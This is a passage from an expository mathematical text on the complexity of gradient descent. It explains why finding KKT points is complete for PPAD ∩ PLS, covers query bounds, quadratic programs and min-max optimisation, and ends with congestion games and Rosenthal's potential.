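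GD-Local-Search reduces to GD-Fixpoint by replacing ε with ε/L. As in the proof that CLS lies in PPAD, a step from x to x′ of length at most ε/L changes f by at most ε, unless x and x′ violate the Lipschitz condition on f.

To reduce GD-Fixpoint to KKT, replace ε by ε/η, and let x be an ε/η-KKT point. If x and x − η∇f(x) both lie in the interior of D, the step has length η‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε, as required. At the boundary we need two inequalities. As x′ is the point of D closest to x − η∇f(x), we have ‖x − x′‖² ≤ η⟨∇f(x), x − x′⟩. We also have ⟨Aᵀμ, x − x′⟩ ≥ 0, because μ is positive only for inequalities that hold with equality at x, and x′ satisfies those inequalities too. Together they give

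‖x − x′‖² ≤ η⟨∇f(x) + Aᵀμ, x − x′⟩ ≤ η · (ε/η) · ‖x − x′‖,

and dividing by ‖x − x′‖ shows that the step has length at most ε.

To reduce KKT to GD-Local-Search, choose the step size 1/L and the precision ε²/(8L). Taylor's theorem and the inequality for the closest point give

f(x) − f(x′) ≥ ⟨∇f(x), x − x′⟩ − (L/2)‖x − x′‖² ≥ (L/2)‖x − x′‖².

If the step lowers f by at most ε²/(8L), its length is therefore at most ε/(2L). We return x′ as the KKT point because x itself may not be one. For example, let f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1. From a tiny positive x, the step leads to 0 and hardly lowers f, so x solves GD-Local-Search. But the gradient at x is 1 and x is not on the boundary, so x is not a KKT point, while 0 is. In general, x′ satisfies the KKT condition up to an error of ε. The length of the step contributes at most ε/2, and so does the change in the gradient between x and x′,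 which is at most L · ε/(2L).

Each of the two stopping rules places its problem in one of the two classes. GD-Local-Search is a local search in which f is the function to minimize and x′ is the candidate improvement on x. Rounding points to a fine grid turns it into an instance of LocalOpt, as with Continuous-Localopt, so it is in PLS. In GD-Fixpoint, the map from x to x′ is continuous and sends D to itself, so finding an approximate fixed point is in PPAD. Since the three problems reduce to one another, all three are in both classes.

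### Turning a graph into a landscape

To prove hardness, Fearnley and colleagues reduce Either-Solution(End-of-Line, Iter) to KKT on the unit square. From an End-of-Line instance with 2ⁿ vertices and an Iter instance with 2ᵐ nodes, they construct a function f such that every KKT point of f gives a solution to one of the two instances.

Hubáček and Yogev, in *Hardness of Continuous Local Search*, had already drawn a path in the square as a staircase that goes only right and up, with a potential that improves steadily along it. Their variant of End-of-Line adds a circuit that gives each vertex's distance from the start of the path, which let them lay out every edge in the same direction. They noted that drawing an arbitrary End-of-Line instance this way would place PPAD inside CLS, and hence inside PLS. Some edges of a general instance must therefore lead backwards, and these edges must break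 the construction somewhere.

The new reduction divides the domain into 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ big squares and puts vertex v in the v-th square of the diagonal, counted from the bottom left. An edge from u to a higher-numbered vertex v becomes a green path that runs right from u's square to column v, then up to v's square. If v has a lower number than u, the edge becomes an orange path that runs left to column v, then down to v's square. Green paths stay below the diagonal and orange paths above it, so a green path can meet an orange path only on the diagonal.

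The rest of the landscape is the environment, coloured black. Fearnley and colleagues first define heights on a grid with coordinates from 0 to N, where N = 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁺⁴. The grid divides each big square into 2ᵐ⁺⁴ × 2ᵐ⁺⁴ small squares, and each path is two small squares wide. The colour of a grid point determines its height:

| Colour | Height at (x, y) | Directions in which it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Red | x − y + 4N + 20 | left and up |
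| Orange | −x − y + 4N + 10 | right and up |
| Black | x + y | left and down |
| Green | −x − y − 10 | right and up |
| Blue | x − y − 2N − 20 | left and up |

At every grid point, each colour would give a height at least 10 above that of the next colour in the table. Green paths are therefore trenches whose floor falls in the direction of the edge, and orange paths are walls whose top rises in that direction. The environment falls towards the bottom left corner, where the green path of vertex 1 begins. The environment alone would have a minimum there, and the start of a path would also create a KKT point. The square of vertex 1 combines the two so that they cancel, and a descent that reaches the corner continues along the path.

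The first example of End-of-Line had the paths 1 → 6 → 3 and 4 → 8, a cycle between 2 and 7, and the isolated vertex 5. Its diagonal squares look like this:

| Vertex | Path in | Path out | KKT point in its square? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | green, to 6 | no |
| 2 | orange, from 7 | green, to 7 | yes, but 2 is not a solution |
| 3 | orange, from 6 | none | yes, and 3 is a solution |
| 4 | none | green, to 8 | yes, and 4 is a solution |
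| 5 | none | none | no |
| 6 | green, from 1 | orange, to 3 | yes, but 6 is not a solution |
| 7 | green, from 2 | orange, to 2 | yes, but 7 is not a solution |
| 8 | green, from 4 | none | yes, and 8 is a solution |

The trench that ends at vertex 8 has a local minimum there. At vertex 4, where a trench begins, the environment slopes down to the left and the trench slopes down to the right, with a point of zero gradient in between. Both vertices are genuine solutions, so the reduction can allow KKT points there. If a vertex has two paths of the same colour, the reduction joins them in a smooth bend without a KKT point.

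Two green paths may cross, as 1 → 6 and 2 → 7 do in column 6 and row 2. The reduction handles crossings with a trick of Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng. The path that enters the square from the left now leaves at the top, and the path that enters from below leaves on the right, so the two no longer touch. This changes which vertices the paths connect but doesn't create or remove any ends. The example has three such crossings. After the rerouting, the trench from vertex 1 runs up column 6 to row 2, switches to column 7, switches again to column 8 in row 4, and ends at vertex 8, whereas the path from vertex 1 in the original graph ends at vertex 3. The answer 8 is still correct, but the trick would fail if the task were to find the end of the path from vertex 1.

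The landscape contains exponentially many squares, so a reduction cannot write it out and must instead produce small circuits that compute the height at any given point. This is possible because two evaluations determine which paths run through a big square. In the big square at column a and row b below the diagonal, a green path runs left to right if S(b) > a, turns upwards if S(b) = a, and runs bottom to top if P(a) < b. Similar conditions apply to orange paths above the diagonal.

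### The PLS-Labyrinth

The false solutions at vertices 2, 6 and 7 remain. At vertex 6, a green trench arrives from below and meets an orange wall that leads off to the left. The floor of the trench falls all the way to the junction and no further, so there is a KKT point even though the path through vertex 6 continues. Such points are also easy to find, because they occur where an edge to a higher vertex is followed by an edge to a lower one.

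Fearnley and colleagues build a structure at each junction, the PLS-Labyrinth, that moves these KKT points to places that reveal a solution of the Iter instance. The labyrinth at vertex 6 sits on top of the orange wall, with its bottom right corner just above the junction. It consists of 2ᵐ × 2ᵐ medium squares, each made up of 4 × 4 small ones. Node u of the Iter instance lies on the diagonal, in column u from the right and row u from the bottom.

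For every node u with C(u) > u, a channel runs up column u from the orange wall to the diagonal. Its floor is blue, lower than everything else, and falls as the channel climbs the page. Its left rim is orange. The channel of node 1 begins at the junction and continues the descent from the green trench. What happens on the diagonal depends on C:

- If C(u) is not a fixed point of C, the channel turns left and runs along row u, now entirely blue, until it joins the channel in column C(u).
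- If C(u) is a fixed point, the channel stops, which creates a local minimum. But then C(u) > u and C(C(u)) = C(u), so u solves the Iter instance.

In the earlier example, C sends 1 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 7, 5 to 6 and 6 to 8. A descent from the junction goes up column 1, left to column 3, up to row 3, left to column 4 and up to row 4. The channel stops there because C(4) = 7 is a fixed point. Another channel goes up column 5, joins the one in column 6 and stops in row 6. The KKT points in the labyrinth lie in the squares of nodes 4 and 6, the only solutions of the instance.

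A channel that runs along a row may meet other channels before it reaches column C(u). If so, it flows into the first one, and a new blue channel starts on the far side. The new channel creates no KKT point, since both it and the environment fall to the left. Restarting the channel keeps the landscape easy to compute, because we can decide whether a channel should pass through a given square by evaluating C at a few nodes. Without the restart, we would also have to check whether an earlier channel had already absorbed it, which could mean searching exponentially many columns.

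Vertex 7 gets the same labyrinth as vertex 6. At vertex 2, both neighbours have higher numbers, so an orange wall arrives and a green trench leaves. For this vertex, the reduction rotates the labyrinth by 180 degrees and turns the landscape upside down, which swaps green and orange and replaces blue with red. The hidden points are then local maxima, which also count as KKT points. All the labyrinths contain the same Iter instance, so a KKT point in any of them gives a solution to that instance.

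### Filling in the small squares

So far, f has values only at grid points. To make it differentiable everywhere, Fearnley and colleagues also assign each grid point an arrow that points left, right, up or down and gives the direction of steepest descent. They then fill each small square by bicubic interpolation, which uses a polynomial of the form

f(x, y) = Σ aᵢⱼ xⁱyʲ, with i and j running from 0 to 3.

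Sixteen numbers determine the sixteen coefficients, four for each corner: the height, the slopes in the two directions, and the mixed second derivative. The corner's arrow, which has length 1/2, determines the slopes, and the mixed derivative is always 0. Neighbouring squares use the same numbers at their shared corners, so the heights and gradients agree along their common edge. The simpler bilinear interpolation that Hubáček and Yogev used would leave creases along these edges.

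A smooth function can have stationary points that are not apparent from its values on the grid, so the proof must also cover the interiors of the squares. The construction uses 101 kinds of small square, distinguished by the colours and arrows at their corners. In an early version of the paper, Fearnley and colleagues checked each kind with Z3, a program that decides whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. They confirmed that a square contains a 0.01-KKT point only if the square lies directly at a solution of End-of-Line or Iter.

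They later added a proof that readers can check by hand. Reflecting a square, swapping its two axes or turning it upside down has the same effect on the interpolated function, and none of these operations creates a KKT point. Up to such symmetries, all squares away from genuine solutions fall into four groups. In the simplest group, all four arrows point the same way, say to the right. Let the heights be a and b at the top left and top right corners, and c and d at the bottom left and bottom right. The heights agree with the arrows, so a ≥ b + 1 and c ≥ d + 1. With s = y²(3 − 2y), which lies between 0 and 1, the slope to the right is

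∂f/∂x = −1/2 − 3x(1 − x)(1 + 2(1 − s)(c − d − 1) + 2s(a − b − 1)).

Nothing in the large bracket is negative, so the slope is at most −1/2 throughout the square, far from the 0.01 that a KKT point allows. The other three groups contain squares whose arrows disagree. The proof divides each of these squares into two regions and shows that one slope is clearly negative in each region. Fearnley and colleagues regard the two proofs as complementary because the hand proof does not rely on the software, and the computer's check of all 101 squares does not rely on the symmetry argument. A short separate argument excludes KKT points on the boundary of the domain.

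Finally, the reduction shrinks the domain to the unit square by replacing f(x, y) with f(Nx, Ny)/N. The slopes keep the same values but change N times as fast across the square. The gradient now has Lipschitz constant 2²ⁿ⁺²ᵐ⁺²⁶, while ε stays at 0.01. For the two small examples, with n = m = 3, the constant is 2³⁸, or about 275 billion. Dividing f by this constant gives an equivalent instance with Lipschitz constant 1 and an exponentially small ε. The hardness result relies on this precision, because gradient descent is fast enough at moderate precision.

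### Why the labyrinth fits only at a junction

If a labyrinth could hide any KKT point, the End-of-Line instance would be unnecessary. We could take a graph with a single edge from vertex 1 to vertex 2, whose only solution is vertex 2, and hide the KKT point at vertex 2 as well. Every KKT point would then solve the Iter instance, so KKT would be PLS-hard. Since KKT lies in PPAD, PLS would be a subset of PPAD.

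The geometry prevents this. Every channel that climbs a column has an orange rim, which must grow out of an orange wall. If the rim began in the open environment, its first point would be a local maximum whose location is easy to compute. The channel of node 1 also needs the junction of a trench and a wall, and the end of a single green or orange path has only one of the two.

A different gadget that evaluates C as the labyrinth does would not help either. Buresh-Oppenheim and Morioka proved that no black-box reduction leads from Iter to End-of-Line, and a gadget that could hide any KKT point would provide one. The KKT points where trenches meet walls are also unavoidable. Without them, every KKT point would solve the End-of-Line instance, but Morioka's separation rules out a black-box reduction from End-of-Line to a problem in PLS. The construction therefore needs both the Iter instance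 and the End-of-Line instance.

The boundedness of the domain also matters. In *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, Hollender and Zampetakis (2023) studied the same question on the whole plane, for functions whose values stay within fixed bounds. There, finding a point where the gradient has length at most ε is PLS-complete. A solution exists because each step from a point with a longer gradient lowers f by at least a fixed amount, and f is bounded below. But Brouwer's theorem does not apply to an unbounded domain, so the argument that placed KKT in PPAD no longer works. The hardness proof covers the plane with copies of a square tile. Each tile has one box that contains all its minima and another that contains all its maxima, and finding a stationary point in either box requires solving an Iter instance but no End-of-Line instance.

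Finding KKT points on a bounded domain therefore reduces to finding stationary points on the plane, but there is no efficient black-box reduction in the other direction. Hollender and Zampetakis found this surprising, since constraints usually make optimisation harder. Here the constraints guarantee additional solutions, because a point on a bounded domain also counts if the boundary stops the descent.

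### What follows for continuous local search

GD-Local-Search is a special case of Continuous-Localopt, the problem that defines CLS. The potential p is f, and g is the projected gradient step, whose Lipschitz constant is at most ηL + 1. The reductions therefore form a chain that starts with Either-Solution and passes through KKT and GD-Local-Search to Continuous-Localopt on the square. A third coordinate that nothing depends on turns this into the three-dimensional problem in the definition. Every problem in PPAD ∩ PLS thus reduces to a problem in CLS, and since CLS was already known to lie in both classes,

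CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS.

The equality CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS refuted the conjecture of Daskalakis and Papadimitriou. It also implies that the CLS-complete problems Banach and Metametric Contraction are complete for the whole intersection. Fearnley and colleagues describe PPAD ∩ PLS as the class of all problems that gradient descent on a bounded domain can solve. Gradient descent can solve a problem in this sense if any instance can be translated into a function whose stopping points encode solutions, though the descent may take exponentially many steps to reach one.

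The theorem also settled several questions about the definition of CLS, including whether the number of dimensions matters. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had used three, and each further dimension might have given a larger class. For Brouwer's theorem, one can reduce higher dimensions to lower ones by going through End-of-Line, but no discrete problem was known that could be used this way for CLS until the theorem showed that Either-Solution can. Continuous-Localopt lies in PPAD ∩ PLS in any number of dimensions, and every problem in that class reduces to the two-dimensional version.

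In one dimension, we can find a KKT point in polynomial time, so the problem is not complete for the class unless every problem in the class can be solved in polynomial time. Suppose f is defined on an interval. If its derivative is not negative at the left end, that end is a KKT point, because f does not fall to the right and we cannot move left past the boundary. The right end is a KKT point if the derivative there is not positive. Otherwise, the derivative is negative at the left end and positive at the right end, and binary search finds a point in between where it is nearly zero. This binary search does not extend to two dimensions, because knowing the gradient along a curve is not in general enough to determine which side of the curve contains a KKT point.

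The gradient descent problem is no easier in the worst case when the input is guaranteed to be well-formed, so its hardness does not depend on the violation solutions. In the instances that the reduction constructs, the circuit for ∇f computes the gradient of f, and both functions are Lipschitz-continuous with the stated constant. The other reductions in the chain preserve this property. In the hard instances of Metametric Contraction, by contrast, the only solutions are violations.

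The type of circuit does not matter much either. A linear arithmetic circuit may add, subtract, take maxima and minima, and multiply by constants, but it cannot multiply two variable quantities or compare them. Such circuits compute only continuous, piecewise-linear functions, which are always Lipschitz with a constant we can write in polynomially many bits. Fearnley and colleagues proved that Continuous-Localopt remains complete when linear circuits compute both functions, even in two dimensions, so the definition of CLS needs no violations.

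Their proof approximates an arbitrary Lipschitz function by a linear circuit. The circuit rounds points to cells of a fine grid and looks up the function's value for each cell. Rounding is discontinuous, so the circuit can get it wrong for points near the borders between cells. In n dimensions, it therefore uses 2n + 1 points close to its input x, spaced so that at most n of them lie too near a border. It computes a value for each point and outputs the median, which it can find using only maxima and minima. At least n + 1 of the values are correct, so the median always lies between two correct values. Earlier constructions for Nash equilibria took the average, in which one wrong value can cause a much larger error.

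A piecewise-linear function has no gradient at its creases. For such functions, Fearnley and colleagues define a version of gradient descent that estimates each partial derivative from two nearby values,

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is the unit vector in direction i and h is a small distance. Finding a point where this method stops is also complete for PPAD ∩ PLS on the unit square. It was the first complete problem for the class whose input contains only one arithmetic circuit, since the others need a second one for the gradient, the move or the distance.

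## When is gradient descent fast all the same?

Gradient descent solves the KKT problem in polynomial time unless ε is exponentially small or the Lipschitz constant is exponentially large, so the problem can be hard only in those cases.

### Counting the steps

Suppose ∇f is L-Lipschitz and the step size is 1/L, and ignore the boundary for now. As the reduction from KKT to GD-Local-Search showed, a step from x to x′ then lowers f by at least (L/2)‖x − x′‖². The step has length ‖∇f(x)‖/L, so

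f(x) − f(x′) ≥ ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L).

As long as the gradient is longer than ε, each step therefore lowers f by at least ε²/(2L). If f takes values between 0 and 1, it cannot fall by more than 1 in total, so within 2L/ε² steps gradient descent finds a point where the gradient has length at most ε. On a bounded domain, the same reduction gives a similar bound. A step that does not end at an ε-KKT point lowers f by more than ε²/(8L), so 8L/ε² steps are enough. The number of variables appears in neither bound, although each step takes longer when there are more of them.

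For L = 10 and ε = 0.01, the first bound is 200,000 steps, which a computer can easily manage. For L = 10 and ε = 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, it is 20 · 2¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10³¹ steps, which would take 800 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Yet the input has hardly grown, since 2⁻⁵⁰ takes only about 50 bits to write down. Each additional bit of precision multiplies the bound by four, so the bound is exponential in the number of bits in ε. For this reason, Fearnley and colleagues call the exponentially small parameters in their theorem "a necessary evil".

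For convex functions, high precision is cheap. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Such a function lies above all its tangent planes:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩.

Every point y with ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ > 0 is therefore worse than x, so a single gradient rules out everything on one side of x. Cutting-plane methods compute the gradient at the centre of the remaining region, discard the part it rules out, and repeat. In d dimensions, they need on the order of d · log(1/ε) gradients to get within ε of the minimum, as Bubeck and Mikulincer (2020) note in *How to trap a gradient flow*. In two dimensions, ε = 2⁻⁵⁰ takes a few hundred gradients at most, and another bit of precision adds only a few more. Without convexity, the gradient at x does not rule out distant points, and a cut may discard all the KKT points.

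### How many queries any algorithm needs

Researchers have largely settled how much faster than gradient descent an algorithm can find stationary points of non-convex functions in the black-box setting, where it can only query f and ∇f. Yair Carmon and colleagues proved that no algorithm improves on gradient descent's order of 1/ε² queries if the number of dimensions exceeds about 1/ε². Better methods exist in fewer dimensions.

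Stephen Vavasis found a faster algorithm for the unit square in 1993. With L = 1, it first evaluates f on a grid of about 1/ε points, spaced about √ε apart. Since f is flat around its minimum, the best grid point has a value within about ε of the lowest. Gradient descent from that point can lower f by only another ε or so, and each step lowers it by at least about ε², so it takes at most about 1/ε steps. Vavasis also proved that every deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries.

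Bubeck and Mikulincer extended this lower bound to randomised algorithms and nearly matched it with an algorithm that traps the path of steepest descent. Suppose this path starts at a point x inside a rectangle. While the gradient is longer than ε, f falls by at least ε per unit of path length. If the path leaves the rectangle without passing a stationary point, it must cross the boundary at a point where f is lower than f(x) by at least ε times its distance from x. If no boundary point is that low, the rectangle contains a stationary point. About 1/√ε queries are enough to check this, because f is flat along the boundary around its lowest point there. The algorithm uses such checks to confine the search to smaller and smaller rectangles.

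Hollender and Zampetakis removed the last logarithmic factor between the two bounds. They also settled the number of queries for the whole plane, where they obtained the lower bound from the reduction that proves PLS-completeness. These are the best possible numbers of queries, up to constant factors, when ∇f is 1-Lipschitz:

| Domain | Queries to find a stationary or KKT point |
|---|---|
| Line or interval | log(1/ε) |
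| Square | 1/√ε |
| Plane | 1/ε |
| Space with more than about 1/ε² dimensions | 1/ε² |

For ε = 2⁻⁵⁰, 1/√ε is 2²⁵, or about 34 million, far less than the 2¹⁰¹ steps in the bound for gradient descent. But 1/√ε is still exponential in the number of bits in ε, since it doubles with every two extra bits.

*Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness* (Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) gives an algorithm for the square that needs only about ε^(−1/3) queries if the second derivatives of f are also Lipschitz. On the plane, deterministic algorithms still need on the order of 1/ε queries under the same condition. The number of queries also depends on whether an algorithm can query the values of f or, like gradient descent, only its gradients. On the line, a deterministic algorithm that can query only gradients needs on the order of 1/ε² queries instead of log(1/ε). In two dimensions, Zhou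 and colleagues improved on gradient descent with a randomised algorithm that uses about ε^(−4/3) gradients, refuting a conjecture that this was impossible.

Query bounds need no unproven assumptions, but Babichenko and Rubinstein point out that these bounds cannot rule out fast algorithms for functions with an explicit description. For example, a quadratic polynomial in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients. An algorithm can compute them all from the polynomial's values at 5,151 well-chosen points and then needs no more queries, however small ε is. It still has to find a KKT point, and query bounds don't measure how long that takes. The completeness theorem of Fearnley and colleagues also covers algorithms that examine the circuits for f and ∇f, but it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if some problem in PPAD ∩ PLS has none.

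### Long computations on easy problems

As with the simplex method, a proof that gradient descent can behave in a complicated way would not show that the problem it solves is hard. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) studies a version of gradient descent that takes each step on a different function, such as the error on one training example. The paper uses it to train a support vector machine, a simple type of classifier, by repeatedly cycling through a list of examples in the same order.

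With suitably chosen examples, training the classifier carries out a computation on its weights. A weight of 1 stands for "true", −1 for "false", and 0 for a value not yet computed. A fixed number of updates evaluates one gate of a circuit, and each pass through the list of examples runs the whole circuit on the output of the previous pass. Training can therefore simulate any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory. Even predicting whether the first weight will ever become positive is as hard as any problem solvable with that much memory.

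The training problem itself is easy, though, because its objective is convex, and the weights approach the best solution while they compute. Linear programming is also easy, yet John Fearnley and Rahul Savani proved that the simplex method can encode any computation that uses polynomial memory. The theorem about KKT points differs from these results because it gives evidence that no algorithm, even one unrelated to gradient descent, solves the problem quickly.

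### Quadratic polynomials

The original completeness proof needs circuits to describe its landscape. Babichenko and Rubinstein showed that a polynomial of degree 5, written out as a sum of terms, is enough if it may have many variables. Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs*, reduced the degree to 2. Their problem, Quadratic-KKT, asks for a KKT point of

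p(x) = xᵀQx + cᵀx on the box [0,1]ⁿ,

where Q is a matrix and c a vector. They proved that it is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, which answered a question open since 1992. Degree 1 would be linear programming, so the degree cannot be reduced further unless the whole class is easy.

The difficulty comes from the boundary. The gradient of a quadratic polynomial is linear, so linear programming can find a point of the box where the gradient is zero, if there is one. But a KKT point may also have some variables at 0 and others at 1. Once we know which variables are at 0 and which are at 1, we can find the others with a linear program, but there are 3ⁿ possibilities, since each variable can be at 0, at 1, or in between. In two dimensions there are only nine, so Quadratic-KKT is easy on the square and becomes hard only as the number of variables grows.

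The proof starts from the KKT problem on the unit square and turns a circuit into a quadratic polynomial. Each gate gets a variable for its output and a squared penalty for a wrong value. For example, a circuit can compute f(x₁, x₂) = −2(x₁ + x₂) with the gates x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = −2x₃. The corresponding polynomial is

p = (x₃ − x₁ − x₂)² + δ(x₄ + 2x₃)² + δ²x₄,

where δ > 0 is small. The last term favours a low output. Let x₃ and x₄ range widely enough that they never reach a boundary. At a KKT point, the derivatives of p with respect to both are then zero, which gives

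x₄ = −2x₃ − δ/2 and x₃ = x₁ + x₂ + δ².

Both gates have small errors, which carry the effect of the last term back to the inputs as a scaled copy of the gradient of f. The derivative of p with respect to x₁ is −2(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) = −2δ², which is δ² times the derivative of f, and the same holds for x₂. Every KKT point of p therefore gives a KKT point of f. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, works backwards through a circuit in the same way. Later gates need smaller weights so that they don't distort earlier ones, which makes the coefficients exponentially small in deep circuits.

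Circuits with only linear gates compute linear functions, whose KKT points are easy to find. The box constraints make the gates non-linear. If x₃ must stay between 0 and 1, the penalty drives it to T(x₁ + x₂), where T replaces negative numbers by 0 and numbers above 1 by 1. Circuits of these gates can compute complicated piecewise-linear functions. But when a gate truncates its value, the simple penalty passes back the wrong gradient, so the proof adds two variables per gate to absorb the excess.

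The remaining obstacle is that backpropagation can return the wrong slope. For example, the circuit T(2x)/2 + T(x − 1/2) computes x, which has slope 1 everywhere, but at x = 1/2 both gates are about to truncate and backpropagation may return 0. In similar circuits, this creates false KKT points. The proof therefore replaces the original function with the maximum of many "mesas", steep-sided hills centred on the points of a fine grid. The top of each mesa has half the gradient of the original function at its centre, which leaves enough room for small errors in the gates without creating KKT points in new places.

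The goal in Quadratic-KKT is to find an exact KKT point, and one with rational coordinates of polynomial length always exists. The problem remains complete if we accept an ε-KKT point for an exponentially small ε. For moderate ε, an algorithm Yinyu Ye published in 1998 is fast because its running time grows only slightly faster than 1/ε. *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (2024) extends the completeness result to the simplex, where the variables are non-negative and add up to 1.

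Nor are the tiny coefficients essential. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026), in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients*, proved that Quadratic-KKT remains complete when all coefficients are integers of polynomial size. They replace each term s·2⁻ᵏxy, where s is 1 or −1, by a chain of m = k + 2 new variables. For given x and y, the chain has only one KKT point, where the i-th variable is

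uᵢ = (2^(1−i) · x − s · 2^(i−m) · y)/3.

The first part carries the value of x along the chain and halves it at each variable, while the second part does the same for y in the opposite direction. At this point, the chain contributes exactly s·2⁻ᵏxy to the polynomial, although its coefficients are small integers. The solution now needs the exponential precision that the coefficients needed before. Gradient descent still finds an approximate KKT point of such a polynomial quickly, since L is not large, but it may take exponentially many steps to come close enough to an exact KKT point.

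### Min-max problems

In a min-max problem, one player chooses x to make f(x, y) small, and an opponent chooses y to make it large. Gradient descent-ascent moves both at once:

x′ = Π(x − η∇_x f(x, y)) and y′ = Π(y + η∇_y f(x, y)),

where Π again returns points to the domain. The task is to find a point that this map moves by at most ε. Brouwer's theorem guarantees one, so the problem is in PPAD. But f no longer serves as a potential function, because the ascent can undo what the descent achieves. For f(x, y) = xy, a step near the origin leads from (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). The process circles around the solution (0, 0) and gets slightly further away with each step.

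Other methods solve this example, and all problems where f is convex in x and concave in y, even to high precision. In general, though, min-max problems are hard even at precisions that gradient descent reaches easily in minimisation. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that the problem is PPAD-complete even if 1/ε and the Lipschitz constants are only polynomial in the number of variables, d, and that every black-box algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d. Like other PPAD-complete problems, this one probably lies outside PPAD ∩ PLS.

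Their proof relies on coupled constraints, where the points available to one player depend on the other's choice. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) found a simpler proof in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*. Let F be a function that assigns a vector to each point, let

f(x, y) = ⟨F(x), x − y⟩,

and let the constraints force y to stay close to x. The gradient with respect to y is −F(x), and the gradient with respect to x is almost F(x). Descent in x and ascent in y therefore push both players in nearly the same direction, −F(x). A solution is a point where this push is close to zero or only the boundary resists it. Unlike a gradient, F may lead around in circles, and finding such a point is PPAD-hard even if F is linear up to a constant. In that case, f is a quadratic polynomial.

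Under product constraints, each player has a fixed domain, such as a cube. If f is concave in y, known algorithms need only polynomially many queries in d and 1/ε, so the hardness in the coupled case depends on the constraints. For general f, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness on the cube, again with 1/ε polynomial in d. Here the constraints cannot keep y close to x, and f cannot simply reward both players for closeness, because the game is zero-sum.

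Their reduction instead uses the distance between the players' variables to encode a circuit. Each node has its own variables x and y, which represent 1 if they are far apart and 0 if they are close. If a node should have the value 1, f includes a term like ⟨F(x), x − y⟩ for that node. Then either x and y are far apart, as they should be, or they are close and give a solution for F. The PLS-Labyrinth also hides unwanted solutions inside a hard problem, but there the hidden problem had to come from PLS, whereas here both the circuit problem and the problem for F are PPAD-hard.

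The black-box version is also hard. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) prove in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that every algorithm on the cube needs a number of queries exponential in d, even if 1/ε is polynomial in d. The bound holds whether or not PPAD is hard, even for algorithms with unlimited computing time between queries.

Min-max problems arise in training generative adversarial networks, where one neural network produces artificial data and another tries to tell it from real data. Daskalakis and colleagues observe that gradient methods are unstable and oscillate on these problems, whereas their success at minimising non-convex functions drives much of the progress in deep learning. Bernasconi and Castiglioni argue that non-convexity does not satisfactorily explain the difficulty, since finding stationary points of non-convex functions is tractable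 at moderate precision. They propose PPAD-hardness as a more fundamental reason. However, their theorem is about the worst case and leaves open whether the functions that arise in training are hard.

With only one variable per player, a grid search over the square finds an approximate solution with about 1/ε² queries, so moderate precision is easy again. High precision remains hard. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, reduce every problem in PPAD ∩ PLS to the two-variable problem. They adapt the landscape of trenches and walls to descent in x and ascent in y, and rule out false solutions on the boundary, where the two kinds of step behave differently. They also prove that every deterministic algorithm needs at least order 1/√ε queries, the same order as for minimisation on the square. Nobody has shown that the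 two-variable problem lies in PLS, so it may be harder than finding a point where gradient descent stops.

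## Why do congestion games belong to both classes?

Players in a congestion game interfere with each other, but a single potential function measures what each player gains or loses by switching strategies. Finding an equilibrium is therefore a local search problem as well as a fixed-point problem. Min-max problems lack a potential function because one player's gain is the other's loss.

A congestion game has n players and a finite set of resources, such as the roads of a network. Each of a player's actions is a set of resources, for example the roads along a route. Each player who uses resource r incurs a cost c_r(k), which depends only on the number k of players using it. A player's total cost is the sum of these costs over the resources in their chosen set.

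Suppose three drivers each choose between two roads. Road A takes k minutes when k drivers use it, and road B takes 2k minutes. If all three take A, each trip takes 3 minutes, and a driver who switches to B needs only 2. Once one driver has switched, every trip takes 2 minutes. A driver who then moved from A to B would need 4 minutes, and one who moved from B to A would need 3, so the drivers have reached a pure Nash equilibrium.

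### Rosenthal's potential

Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has a pure equilibrium. For a choice of actions s, let n_r be the number of players who use resource r. Rosenthal's potential adds up the costs of the first user, the second user and so on, for every resource:

Φ(s) = Σ_r (c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(n_r)).

Suppose one player switches from a set S to a set S′ while the others stay put. Resources in both sets or in neither keep the same number of users. A resource that is only in S loses a user, so its sum loses the last term, c_r(n_r), which is what the player was paying for it. A resource that is only in S′ gains the term c_r(n_r + 1), which is what the player now pays for it. The potential therefore changes by exactly the player's change in cost. Since there are finitely many choices of actions, one of them has the lowest potential, and there no player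 can lower their cost by switching alone. ∎

The potentials in the example are:

| Drivers on A and B | Cost on A | Cost on B | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 | – | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 9 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 9 |
| 0 and 3 | – | 6 | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 | 18 |

The driver who leaves the crowded road A lowers their own cost by 1, and the potential falls from 6 to 5. The potential differs from the total cost, which is 9 in both the first and the third row. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley later proved a converse to Rosenthal's theorem, showing that every finite game with a potential function of this kind is a congestion game in another form.

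### Finding a pure equilibrium

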